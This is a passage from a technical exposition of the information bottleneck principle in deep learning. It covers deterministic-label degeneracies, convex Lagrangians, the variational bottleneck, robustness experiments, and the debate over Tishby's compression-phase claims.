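The encoder that copies the label some of the time and otherwise outputs a blank is optimal at every point of the diagonal, but it is not a useful summary of a photograph because it compresses only by discarding the whole label. Kolchinsky and colleagues contrast this with ImageNet, whose thousand classes include border collies, golden retrievers and teapots. There, one might hope that as compression increases, a good representation would merge the two dog breeds and keep teapots separate.

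When every photograph has one certain label, any Z that is a function of the label satisfies I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = H(Z), which puts it on the diagonal part of the curve. This includes a Z that merges border collies with golden retrievers, but also one that merges border collies with teapots. If the classes are equally common, both are at the same point. The method measures similarity by comparing label probabilities. A border collie's label probabilities have infinite divergence from a golden retriever's, just as they do from a teapot's, so the data contain no information about which classes are alike.

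DJ Strouse and David Schwab proposed a variant that penalises H(Z) instead of I(X;Z), so that the encoder's random choices are penalised too. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the blank encoder is then no longer optimal, but that every grouping of the classes still is, sensible or not. The variant also has the same problem with β as the original objective, because copying the label is optimal for every β above 1.

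### Making each extra bit cost more

Under the ordinary objective, every bit about the input has the same price. On the diagonal it also brings the same return, one bit about the label, so it is worth keeping either all of the bits or none. Kolchinsky and colleagues proposed squaring the first term:

I(X;Z)² − βI(Z;Y)

Now the price rises with the amount already kept. Write r for I(X;Z) and F(r) for the largest I(Z;Y) at that r. The best point on the curve minimises r² − βF(r), so where the curve is smooth

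2r = βF′(r).

The left side rises with r, while the right side never rises because the curve is concave and its slope F′ cannot increase. The two sides can therefore be equal at only one r for each β, even where the curve is straight. On the diagonal the slope is 1, so r = β/2. With ten balanced classes, β = 2 gives 1 bit, β = 4 gives 2 bits, and any β of 6.64 or more gives the corner. Unlike in the ordinary objective, the meaning of β depends on whether r is measured in bits or nats, because squaring r also squares the conversion factor between them.

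The squared objective restores control over the amount of compression. It does not rule out uninteresting solutions, because it still depends only on I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) and therefore has the same value for any two encoders that match on both.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Three layers of their network computed Z from the image, and further layers predicted the digit from Z. Z was a layer of two units with random noise added, so they could plot each image as a point. Training minimised the prediction error plus an estimate of I(X;Z), and they kept the best of 20 runs for each β.

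With the ordinary objective they found only three kinds of solution:

- Without any penalty on I(X;Z), the network kept about 8 nats about the image, of which only ln 10 = 2.30 concerned the digit.
- With a moderate penalty, I(X;Z) fell to 2.30 nats and prediction did not suffer. The points formed ten compact clusters, one per digit.
- With a strong penalty, all the points fell into a single cluster, and Z held no information.

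In theory, the switch between the last two happens at β = 1, but in practice it happened at about β = 2.2. The paper attributes the difference to practical details of the optimisation.

The squared objective produced intermediate solutions, with 10, 6, 3 and 1 clusters at β = 20, 5, 2 and 0.5. These networks, too, compressed more than is optimal in theory. At β = 5 the formula r = β/2 gives 2.5 nats, more than the label's 2.30, so the best Z would still identify every digit. The network's six clusters can hold at most ln 6 = 1.79 nats.

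The clusters had no evident meaning. In the three-cluster solution, one cluster contained only the 1s, another only the 7s, and the third the other eight digits. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. Since the ten digits are about equally common, any split into groups of eight, one and one does about equally well. No run produced the blank encoder, because a network that adds this kind of noise to two units cannot implement it.

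### Other ways to move along the curve

In *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019), Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund showed that the squared first term can be replaced by u(I(X;Z)), where u is any increasing, strictly convex function, meaning that its slope keeps rising. When the input fixes the label, the best point on the diagonal satisfies u′(r) = β, so one can choose the desired compression first and calculate the β that gives it. With u(r) = eʳ and r in bits, keeping 2 bits takes β = e² ≈ 7.39. The ordinary method needs a series of training runs to find a suitable β, but here a single run is enough in principle.

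In their experiments on MNIST, the networks followed the predicted relation between β and I(X;Z), but in steps. The steps matched the number of clusters, as expected if the networks can only merge whole classes. The choice of u also matters in practice, because a nearly straight u brings back the trouble with the ordinary objective, and a very steep u makes many values of β lead to almost the same compression. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues use the second effect deliberately, choosing u(r) = exp(200(r − 2)) to hold I(X;Z) close to 2 bits for almost any β. In theory, r is 1.974 bits at β = 1 and 1.963 bits at β = 1/8.

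Kudo found that label smoothing, a common training trick, moves a classifier's output along the same diagonal. Label smoothing replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one. For ten classes, the target might be 0.91 for the given class and 0.01 for each of the others. Let Z be a class drawn at random from the network's output probabilities. If the network is flexible enough to match its targets, ordinary training makes Z equal to the label on the training set, which is the corner. Smoothing makes Z a noisy copy of the label, and with the targets above, Z keeps 2.60 of the 3.32 bits. Kudo trained networks on small photographs in ten classes and on pictures of 102 kinds of flower, and they landed on the curve for every amount of smoothing tried. The result concerns only the output, and Kudo notes that the hidden layers could still hold redundant information.

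### Nearly deterministic labels

A few wrong or ambiguous labels do not remove these problems. Kolchinsky and colleagues measure the distance ε between the actual joint distribution p(x,y) and one in which the input fixes the label, by adding up the absolute differences in probability. If a share q of the labels departs from the rule, ε is 2q. With K classes, let

m = 3ε log₂(1/ε) + 5ε log₂ K.

They prove that, for ε up to one half and any β above 1, every solution of the ordinary objective satisfies

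H(Y) − mβ/(β − 1) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ H(Y) + mβ

and that I(Z;Y) is also at least H(Y) − mβ/(β − 1). Suppose there are ten balanced classes and one label in 10,000 is wrong. Then m is 0.011 bits, and at β = 2 the solution lies within about 0.02 bits of the corner. With one label in 100 wrong, m is 0.67 bits and the bound allows a deviation of 1.3 bits, which says little. The blank encoder is likewise within m of the best possible I(Z;Y) at every level of compression.

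For the four photographs, the exact solution approaches the corner much faster than the bound suggests. The table covers different rates of annotator error.

| Wrong labels | β at which Z starts to hold information | β at which Z keeps 0.53 bits | How often the best Z names the wrong animal at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.56 | 1.81 | 1 in 18 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.004 | 1.006 | 1 in a million |
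| none | 1 | 1 | never |

When one label in 100 is wrong, the curve still bends, and each point on it has its own β. But keeping about half a bit in Z requires a β between 1.04 and 1.07, which is hardly practical when a network's actual threshold can be off by a factor of two.

Piran, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2020), in *The Dual Information Bottleneck*, accept that the problem is mathematically well behaved only if the labels are random, so they assume some noise when the labels are deterministic. The solution then depends on the noise assumed. If the noise often swaps the labels "border collie" and "golden retriever", those two classes become similar, and a compressed Z will tend to merge them. Noise that spreads errors evenly over all the classes gives no information about which classes are similar.

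The curve can have straight segments even when the noise is evenly spread. Kolchinsky and colleagues cite a 2003 lemma that the curve has no straight segments if every label is possible for every input. The lemma can't be right in general, because the counterexample of Benger, Asoodeh and Chen has evenly spread noise and meets this condition, but its curve begins with a straight segment.

Labels that record real disagreement between people are more informative than uniformly smoothed labels. Kudo used 10,000 photographs that many people had labelled, and optimised the ordinary information bottleneck objective directly over a table of encoder probabilities. Some of the resulting encoders predicted the labels better than label smoothing did at the same compression. Kudo suggests that this is probably because uniform smoothing ignores which classes resemble each other.

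### When minimal sufficiency is the goal

This is a defect only for someone who wants to explore the trade-off. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that the ordinary objective is a robust way to find the most compressed representation that loses no information about the label, since any β above 1 leads to it. β needs no tuning beyond being made large enough for the network at hand.

With unreliable labels, no finite β does this. For the four photographs, the best Z still sometimes indicates the wrong animal. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the same behaviour for jointly Gaussian variables, where the slope of the curve approaches zero only as β goes to infinity.

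The difference comes from the divergence in the equation for the best encoder. The divergence between the label probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is finite, so the wrong value of Z has a nonzero probability. The divergence between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is infinite, which makes that probability exactly zero.

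## Using the principle as a training objective for neural networks

The alternating algorithm of 1999 works on a table with one row for every input, so it can't be used on photographs. A neural network replaces the table with weights, and training adjusts them by gradient descent, repeatedly moving each weight a little in the direction that lowers the objective. Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested the bottleneck objective as a goal for deep learning in 2015 but did not train any networks on it. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) showed that minimizing I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) directly by gradient descent fails in an ordinary deterministic network.

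### Infinite for some inputs, flat for others

If a network has a single weight w, a continuous input x, and a smooth, increasing activation function such as the sigmoid, then different inputs give different outputs whenever w is not zero. The output z then determines x exactly, so I(X;Z) is infinite. I(Z;Y) cannot exceed H(Y), so the objective is also infinite for every β. Only w = 0 gives a finite value, and the representation is then constant.

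Amjad and Geiger prove that if at least part of the input's distribution is continuous, I(X;Z) is infinite in every layer of a deep network for almost every choice of weights. The proof covers the sigmoid, tanh and the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. I(X;Z) is infinite even in a narrow layer, because a single neuron's output can have infinitely many digits.

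Stored photographs have a finite number of possible pixel values, and a training set has a finite number of photographs, so the objective is finite. As long as no two of the 60,000 training images in MNIST produce exactly the same activity Z, I(X;Z) is log₂ 60,000 = 15.9 bits and I(Z;Y) is the full entropy of the label, about 3.32 bits. These values can change only when a change in the weights makes two images start or stop sharing a value of Z, so the gradient of the objective is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training.

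Both problems can occur in one network that uses the plain ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative number. In an example from the same paper, the input lies between 0 and 1, and the classes occupy separate intervals. Two hidden neurons compute a ramp that is zero up to some point, then climbs, then stays level. If the climb falls in a gap between the intervals, Z has two values, and sliding the ramp within the gap does not change Z. If the climb overlaps an interval where inputs occur, I(X;Z) is infinite.

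### Two networks with the same score

Even if the objective could be minimised, it does not measure how hard it is to read the label from Z, because mutual information stays the same when the values of Z are renamed. Amjad and Geiger show this with pairs of networks.

In one pair of networks, the inputs fall into four regions, which we assume are equally likely. Regions 1 and 3 belong to class 0, and regions 2 and 4 to class 1. For simplicity, each network outputs one number per region. The orderly network maps class 0 to 0 and 1/3, and class 1 to 2/3 and 1. The interleaved network maps class 0 to 0 and 2/3, and class 1 to 1/3 and 1. Both keep 2 bits about the input and the full 1 bit about the label, so they have the same objective value at every β. But a cut-off at 1/2 separates the classes perfectly for the orderly network and does no better than chance for the interleaved one.

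| | Orderly network | Interleaved network |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z) in bits | 2 | 2 |
| I(Z;Y) in bits | 1 | 1 |
| Information about the label after a cut-off at 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| I(X;Z) with noise | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| I(Z;Y) with noise | 0.77 | 0.40 |

(The last two rows belong to the remedy below.)

The other pair of networks concerns robustness, meaning how well a classifier works on slightly altered inputs. Each input has two coordinates. Class 0 lies in a thin strip along the horizontal axis from 0 to 1/2, and class 1 in a thin strip along the vertical axis from 1/2 to 1. One network outputs the sum of the coordinates and separates the classes at 1/2. The other outputs only the vertical coordinate and separates them at 1/4. Ignoring the width of the strips, both classify every input correctly, and both have infinite I(X;Z).

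The sum is sensitive to noise, though, because its boundary touches the ends of both strips. The other network's boundary is 1/4 away from each class. If a little noise moves an input of class 1 to (0, 0.4), the sum puts it in class 0, but the vertical coordinate still puts it in class 1.

### Adding noise

Adding random noise to Z repairs several of these faults. A noisy copy of a real number no longer reveals all its digits, so I(X;Z) becomes finite. If the noise has a smooth distribution, I(X;Z) also varies smoothly with the weights, because the distributions of Z for two photographs with similar activity now partly overlap. Multiplying the activity by random numbers close to 1, known as Gaussian dropout, also works. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* that this keeps I(X;Z) finite for a wide range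 of networks.

Noise also makes distances in Z matter. Suppose noise moves the output in the four-region example to each neighbouring value one time in ten. Few of these moves cross a class boundary in the orderly network, where only the middle pair of neighbours belongs to different classes. In the interleaved network, they all do. I(X;Z) falls to 1.30 bits in both networks, but I(Z;Y) falls to 0.77 bits in the orderly network and 0.40 bits in the interleaved one. The orderly network now scores better on the unmodified objective at every positive β.

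The two terms are still hard to compute. I(X;Z) involves p(z), an average of the encoder over all possible photographs, and I(Z;Y) involves p(y|z), which requires the same kind of average. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alexander Alemi, Ian Fischer, Joshua Dillon and Kevin Murphy replaced both distributions with ones that a computer can evaluate.

### Bounding the two terms

I(X;Z) is the average divergence of p(z|x) from p(z). Replace the unknown p(z) by a reference distribution r(z) of one's own choosing, typically a standard normal distribution for every unit. Call the result R:

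R = Σₓ p(x) D(p(z|x)‖r(z)) = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖r(z))

A divergence is never negative, so R is at least I(X;Z). The two are equal only if r(z) happens to be the true p(z).

For the other term, train a classifier q(y|z) that predicts the label from Z. Its average log loss, called cross-entropy in machine learning, is

C = H(Y|Z) + the average of D(p(y|z)‖q(y|z))

So C is at least H(Y|Z), and I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) is at least H(Y) − C. Putting the two bounds together gives

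I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) ≤ R + βC − βH(Y)

The label's entropy H(Y) is fixed, so we can drop it. Dividing the rest by β gives the loss that the network minimises:

C + R/β

This is the ordinary training loss for classifiers plus a penalty. Alemi and colleagues use β for the weight on the penalty, so their β is 1/β here. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023), which derives this and several related losses from a single framework, puts the weight on prediction, as this text does.

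One step of training then goes like this.

1. The encoder network reads a photograph x and outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each unit of Z.
2. The computer draws a random number ε from the standard normal distribution for each unit and sets z = μ + σε.
3. The classifier turns z into label probabilities, and the loss receives log(1/q) for the true label.
4. The loss also receives 1/β times the divergence from the reference. For a standard normal reference this has a closed form, ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats, added up over the units.
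5. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the classifier.

Step 2 is known as the reparameterisation trick. Drawing z directly from p(z|x) would put a random choice between the weights and the loss, and one can't differentiate through it. In step 2 the randomness comes from ε, which does not depend on the weights, so for a given ε the loss changes smoothly with μ and σ. A single draw of ε per photograph gives a gradient estimate that is correct on average.

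### What the penalty charges for

R can be much larger than I(X;Z), and the gap depends on where the layer places the points. Suppose Z is one unit, half the photographs are cats with μ = 2, half are dogs with μ = −2, and σ is 0.5 for all. Z then identifies the animal almost without error, so I(X;Z) is about ln 2 = 0.69 nats, while R is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 2.32 nats. Doubling Z is a one-to-one change, so I(X;Z) stays the same, but μ becomes ±4, σ becomes 1, and R rises to 8 nats. Even at the scale that minimizes R, near μ = ±0.97 and σ = 0.24, R is 1.42 nats, about twice I(X;Z).

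Training on R limits information and also pulls the clusters towards the origin. The learned classifier in the MNIST network is a single linear layer, so training doesn't reward label information that a linear layer can't extract. Amjad and Geiger therefore regard cross-entropy as a better proxy for the information in the network's output than for I(Z;Y).

A tighter penalty gives each class its own reference distribution r(z|y). The average divergence from it is an upper bound on the superfluous information I(X;Z|Y). Since I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y), we have

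I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) = I(X;Z|Y) − (β − 1)I(Z;Y)

and the objective is the same with a shifted weight. If the references in the cat and dog example match the two clusters, the penalty is zero, which is the correct amount of superfluous information there. Fischer introduced this version as the conditional entropy bottleneck. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020), a comparison of such objectives, notes that it did better than the original in Fischer's experiments, possibly because its reference distributions are more flexible. In October 2026, *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) applied class-specific references to networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses.

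### Results on digits and photographs

Alemi and colleagues first tested their loss on MNIST, with 256 noisy units as Z. At β = 1,000, the bottleneck network misclassified 1.13% of the 10,000 test images, 25 fewer images than the same network without noise or penalty (1.38%). In the same runs, the error was 1.34% with dropout, 1.36% with a penalty on overconfident predictions, and 1.40% with label smoothing. But the original paper on the confidence penalty had reported 1.17%, four more errors than the bottleneck network made, so the ranking depended on training details about as much as on the method.

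The best networks had a penalty of roughly 10 to 100 bits, compared with the 3.32 bits needed to identify a digit. Judged by R, they were far from minimal, although the true I(X;Z) may have been lower. Stronger compression increased the error, which rose steeply once β fell below about 100, whereas in theory any β above 1 is enough when the input determines the label. A loose bound probably explains some of this, because it penalizes each bit more than the objective intends.

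The ImageNet experiment started from a network that someone else had trained, with 80.4% accuracy. Alemi and colleagues took the 1,536 numbers that it computes just before its answer, used them as X, and trained a small bottleneck network on top:

| Network on top | Accuracy | Estimated I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, no penalty | 78.75% | – |
| Noisy units, no penalty | 78.87% | over 10,000 bits |
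| Noisy units, β = 100 | 80.12% | about 45 bits |

None of them beat the original network, but 45 bits is strikingly few for a thousand-class problem, where the label alone takes about 10.

### Adversarial examples, and a second look

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In 2016 experiments, bottleneck networks appeared much harder to fool than deterministic ones. On MNIST, an attack that searches for the smallest effective change reduced the deterministic network's accuracy to 0%, while bottleneck networks retained much of their accuracy over a broad range of β. On ImageNet, the attack was meant to get 30 photographs classified as soccer balls. It succeeded with all 30 against the deterministic network but with only 17 against the bottleneck network, where the changes also had to be almost seven times as large. The bottleneck network still misclassified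 all 30 altered photographs.

Five years later, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, including Alemi, tested the claim again in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021). Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so they can miss a damaging change close by when the loss surface is flat or jagged. The team found signs of this on MNIST. An attacker who may shift every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any image uniform grey, and no classifier can then beat chance. The bottleneck networks scored above chance, so the attack must have missed changes it was allowed to make. With a smaller limit of 0.2 of the brightness range, a stronger attack that restarted from many random points reduced their accuracy to zero.

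The results were less clear for small colour photographs. Under the strongest combination of attacks, deterministic networks had zero accuracy. The accuracy of networks with class-specific references varied a lot between random starts, with one network reaching 15.8%. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated the robustness, and called their own experiments inconclusive on whether any real gain remains.

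In one toy problem, the bottleneck ought to help. The sign of the first feature always matches the label, and this feature is usually far from zero. The sign of the second feature matches the label 90% of the time and flips easily. The best representation keeps only the sign of the first feature, which is 1 bit. The trained network used both features, and an attacker could fool it by shifting the second one by 1.

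### The principle, or the noise and the bounds?

Amjad and Geiger conclude that the objective by itself favours neither simple nor robust representations. When networks trained on versions of it turn out well, they attribute the success to the noise, bounds and learned classifier introduced to make training possible. They suggest designing penalties directly for the wanted properties, such as tight and well-separated clusters, rather than repairing the objective.

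A supporter can reply that noise is consistent with the principle. Tishby and colleagues allowed random encoders from the start, and the best encoder for the four photographs of cats and dogs is random at every finite β. For a noisy network, the original objective is finite and favours the orderly arrangement of classes, as the 0.77 and 0.40 bits show. Amjad and Geiger themselves list noisy networks as a setting where the objective can stay unchanged. Their impossibility results therefore apply only to deterministic networks.

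The ImageNet table supports a second reply. Both noisy networks had the same design, and the one with the penalty was 1.25 points more accurate. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, without a penalty, training drives σ towards zero, so the comparison is between a network with hardly any noise and one with a lot of it. The penalty was R, which also pulls clusters together even when I(X;Z) stays the same. On MNIST, some of the resistance to attacks remained when the penalty was almost zero, and Alemi and colleagues attributed this to the mathematical form of their encoder and classifier, not to compression.

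Adilova and colleagues tested whether low information and tight clusters go together. They note that a network can lower its information by tightening its clusters or by increasing its noise, but that only tight clusters help a simple classifier. They trained around 500 networks, some with class-specific references and some with dropout. In the first group, networks with a stronger information penalty had looser clusters, and the rank correlation between information and looseness was −0.75 on the training data. This was partly because heavily penalized networks classified poorly. In the dropout networks, the relation was weaker and its sign changed between set-ups.

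Amjad and Geiger seem to be right that simplicity and robustness come largely from the noise and the bounds. Their argument doesn't show that the information penalty is useless, and the published comparisons rarely vary one factor at a time.

### Learning the representation once

Each value of β normally requires training a new network from scratch. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, asked which part of the network really has to know β. Their starting point is the linear projection with added noise that is optimal for jointly Gaussian variables. The projection can use the same combinations of the inputs at every β, and only the gain on each combination has to change. With noise of variance 1, a combination with correlation ρ to the label needs

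gain² = (βρ² − 1)/(1 − ρ²), or zero if this is negative.

With ρ = 0.8, the squared gain is 0.78 at β = 2, which corresponds to 0.42 bits about the input, and 4.33 at β = 4, which corresponds to 1.21 bits.

For other data, suppose a network computes a representation U without any penalty, and that only a small compressor after it depends on β. If U is sufficient for the label, nothing is lost, as in Armstrong's result on replacing the input with a sufficient statistic. Tavakoli and Bose add what happens when U is only nearly sufficient, which is the realistic case. Let ε be the lost relevant information I(X;Y|U) in nats, and K the number of classes. When C + R/β is at its ideal value, with both bounds exact, the extra loss from using U is at most

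τ ln(K − 1) + h(τ), where τ = √(ε/2) and h(τ) is the entropy, here in nats, of a variable with probabilities τ and 1 − τ.

This holds for τ up to 1 − 1/K; beyond that, the limit is ln K. For finite inputs, the extra loss also comes close to ε once β is large enough, so the deficit can't be ignored. The guarantee is loose in practice. On MNIST, the estimated ε of 0.009 nats allows an extra loss of 0.39 nats, more than three times the network's cross-entropy of 0.116.

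Tavakoli and Bose ran the experiment on MNIST, images of house numbers, and two sets of small colour photographs. For each collection, they trained a convolutional network on 5,000 images with ordinary cross-entropy, then froze it and used its ten output probabilities as U. These probabilities are the network's estimate of the posterior map. For each of eight values of β between 2 and 200, they trained a small compressor and classifier on U and compared the result with a complete bottleneck network trained for that β.

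Averaged over collections and values of β, accuracy was 65.6% with the frozen network and 57.3% with the complete ones. Using the frozen network reduced the arithmetic operations in training by an estimated factor of 7.7, but reduced training time only by about half. Most of the accuracy advantage came from strong compression. At β = 2, the complete networks had nearly collapsed to a constant and reached 27.7% accuracy, against 47.5% with the frozen network, while at β = 200 the difference was 1.6 points. The average advantage therefore depends considerably on which values of β were chosen.

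Under weak compression, the complete networks had lower cross-entropy than the frozen one, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. They also compressed better at equal R when R was above about 3 nats. A third design, a single network that receives β as an extra input, reached 60.9% accuracy and had a lower average cross-entropy than the frozen network, but took about 3.5 times as long to train.

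The paper also includes an example, equivalent to the four photographs, where the usual Gaussian noise falls short. Adding Gaussian noise to a signal of ±1 cannot match the best Z at any finite β above 1.5625, because some noisy values leave more doubt about the animal than others. Even with an ideal reference and classifier, a network limited to Gaussian noise would fall short of the information curve.

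### Penalties on human-readable concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier with a layer that people can read. To identify a bird, it first predicts attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from them, so a person can correct a wrong attribute and see the answer change. Despite the name, the ordinary design does not limit the information in this layer. The difference between a predicted wing-colour value of 0.81 and one of 0.83 can carry information about the species that is unrelated to wing colour, which researchers call concept leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the remedy as making the part of the representation that stands for each concept both sufficient and minimal, so that it holds all the information about that concept and no other information.

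In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) put a bottleneck penalty on the concept layer. Here C denotes the concepts and Z the layer before them. Training raises I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) and penalises I(X;C) with a weight of 0.5. One version of the loss replaces the information terms with cross-entropies and an estimate of the concepts' entropy. The other keeps I(X;C) as an explicit term and estimates it during training. The researchers added both versions to six existing families of concept models.

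| Classifier with probabilities as concepts, trained jointly | No penalty | Entropy version | Estimator version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on bird species | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% |
| Accuracy on animals | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% |
| Accuracy on mixed objects | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Leakage score on birds (lower is better) | 4.69 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

On the mixed objects, the penalty almost closed the accuracy gap to a network without a concept layer, which reached 86.6%. On birds, where that network reached 91.9%, most of the gap remained. On animals, several of the six model families did slightly worse with a penalty. On birds, leakage fell in every family, and accuracy rose more steadily when the experimenters replaced predicted attributes with the true ones.

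The measurements do not show that compression produced these gains. Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in the layers and found that plain concept models sometimes kept less information about the input than the penalised ones. They interpret this as over-compression, with the plain models discarding useful features as well. They also tried six weights on I(X;C), but the results were inconclusive, so they chose 0.5 without evidence that more or less compression would have changed the outcome.

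## Tishby's account of trained networks and the experiments that tested it

Most classifiers are trained on cross-entropy alone, which includes no penalty for information about the input. Tishby's best-known claim about deep learning, made with Ravid Shwartz-Ziv in 2017, was that these networks compress their inputs anyway. Other researchers have since tried to explain what they observed.

### Layers as points in the information plane

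In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed describing a network in the information plane. Each layer is a point in the plane, and the network is a path along which neither I(X;Z) nor I(Z;Y) can increase. The information curve provides a standard for judging hidden layers, which squared error does not.

A good layer, on this account, throws away as much as it can of what the previous layer held, without losing much information about the label. For a layer Z₂ that reads Z₁, the quantity to minimise is

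I(Z₁;Z₂) + βI(Z₁;Y|Z₂)

with a smaller β for deeper layers. The early layers keep nearly everything, and the late ones give up some label information in return for more compression. The ideal network would extract approximate minimal sufficient statistics with as few layers and neurons as possible.

Tishby and Zaslavsky also offered a tentative explanation of why networks need several layers. A single neuron separates classes with a flat boundary, which is ideal only when the features it reads are independent given the class. Otherwise, earlier layers have to rearrange the features. They suggested that flat boundaries fail at the critical values of β where clusters split. But when the input determines the label, every critical value equals 1, so the critical values can't be used to determine how many layers such a problem needs. The 2015 paper contained no experiment, and its path through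 the information plane was hypothetical.

### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wanted a problem small enough that they knew p(x,y) exactly, so they used the 4,096 patterns and 64 rotation groups described earlier. Each pattern had 12 binary digits representing 12 points on a sphere, and all patterns were equally likely. To label a pattern, they computed a number that rotation does not change, compared it with a threshold, and made the outcome slightly random. The two labels were about equally common, and I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits.

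Their networks had up to seven fully connected layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. The neurons used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, and included no penalty on information or weight size.

For each layer, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into. They calculated I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) from a table of these bin numbers for all 4,096 patterns. They repeated this for 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples.

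When the networks trained on 85% of the patterns, their layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). I(X;Z) then fell over the remaining thousands of epochs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these periods the fitting phase and the compression phase. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended near the same points. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, I(X;Z) also fell, but so did the layers' information about the label.

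Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of the training steps. Until about epoch 350, the average gradient was much larger than its variation between batches, so the weights moved steadily towards lower error. After that the variation was larger, and the weights moved almost at random among settings with low training error. Compression began at the same time. They argued that this random movement maximises H(X|Z), as far as the training error allows, and that I(X;Z) must therefore fall because H(X) is fixed.

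They used the same idea to explain why depth speeds up training. In simple diffusion, the time needed grows exponentially with the amount of compression. If removing 6 nats takes e⁶ ≈ 403 units of time, three layers that remove 2 nats each need 3e² ≈ 22. In their experiment, networks with one hidden layer had not reached good values of I(Z;Y) after 10,000 epochs, while networks with six hidden layers had all the relevant information at the output within 400 epochs.

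They also claimed that trained layers lie on or very near the information curve. For each layer, they put the measured p(y|z) into the 1999 equation for the best encoder and looked for the β that brought the result closest to the layer's actual encoder. The fitted β fell with each successive layer, as proposed in 2015, and the points lay close to the curve.

A second, less symmetric rule gave the same two phases. On MNIST they checked only the gradients, which showed the same transition. They thought this transition was enough for compression to occur, but they did not measure compression on MNIST.

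### What the bins measured

However, the true I(X;Z) of these networks could not have fallen. Amjad and Geiger's analysis implies that a tanh layer without noise almost always keeps the full 12 bits about the 4,096 patterns throughout training. Only the information in the bin numbers fell. This equals their entropy, which drops when more patterns share bins.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues used a single neuron to show how this can produce two phases. The neuron computes tanh(wx), where w is its weight and the input x follows a standard normal distribution. The table gives the binned information, in bits, as w grows. The last column is for a ReLU instead of tanh, with the same bin width.

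| Weight w | tanh, 30 bins | ReLU, bins of the same width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.64 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 4.88 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 5.11 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 6.80 |

At w = 0.1 the tanh outputs crowd around zero and occupy few bins. At w = 1 they fill the 30 bins almost evenly, which gives nearly the maximum of log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits. At w = 100 the neuron saturates, so almost every output lies next to −1 or 1 and the bins distinguish little more than the sign of x. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs spread over more and more bins as w grows.

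If weights start small and grow during training, the estimated mutual information between a tanh neuron and its input rises and then falls, while for a ReLU neuron it only rises. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that weight norms increased significantly in their 2017 networks.

### Four tests by Saxe and colleagues

They first reproduced the 2017 result with the original code and then swapped tanh for ReLU, using 100 bins that reached up to the largest activity in training. The measured I(X;Z) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. To check whether the small problem or the crude estimate explained this result, they trained larger networks on MNIST and used an estimator that treats each activity as the centre of a small Gaussian distribution. The tanh layers compressed again, but in the ReLU network only the output layer, whose neurons saturate, did.

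Next they tested the role of randomness by training with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set, so the weights can't wander at random. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU networks still didn't compress. The transition in the gradients appeared in all the networks, including those that did not compress. They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random wandering describes how weights vary from one training run to another, but H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about inputs in one network with one set of weights, and there is no general reason for it to be large.

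Another possibility was that networks compress without saturating, for instance by making neurons redundant. Saxe and colleagues looked for this in linear networks, whose neurons only add up weighted inputs. They trained a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons to imitate a randomly chosen linear rule. Assuming Gaussian noise of variance 1 on the hidden layer, they could compute I(X;Z) exactly, and it didn't fall. However, their inputs had the same variance in every direction, and they noted that real data may differ.

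In the last test, 70 of the 100 inputs were irrelevant, so a good network had to ignore them. The hidden layer's total information about the input still rose. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs grew at first and then shrank, while its information about the 30 relevant ones was rising. So the network did discard irrelevant information, but it did so while fitting, and the total did not show this. This is probably the most favourable of the four results for the bottleneck principle.

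Saxe and colleagues also objected to comparing networks this way. The bins, or the noise assumed in their place, are not part of the network, and two networks that compute the same function can get different values of I(X;Z). For instance, if a linear neuron multiplies a standard normal input by w and the assumed noise has variance 1, I(X;Z) is ½ log₂(1 + w²). This is 0.5 bits at w = 1 and 3.33 bits at w = 10. If the layer after the w = 10 neuron divides by 10, both networks compute the same output.

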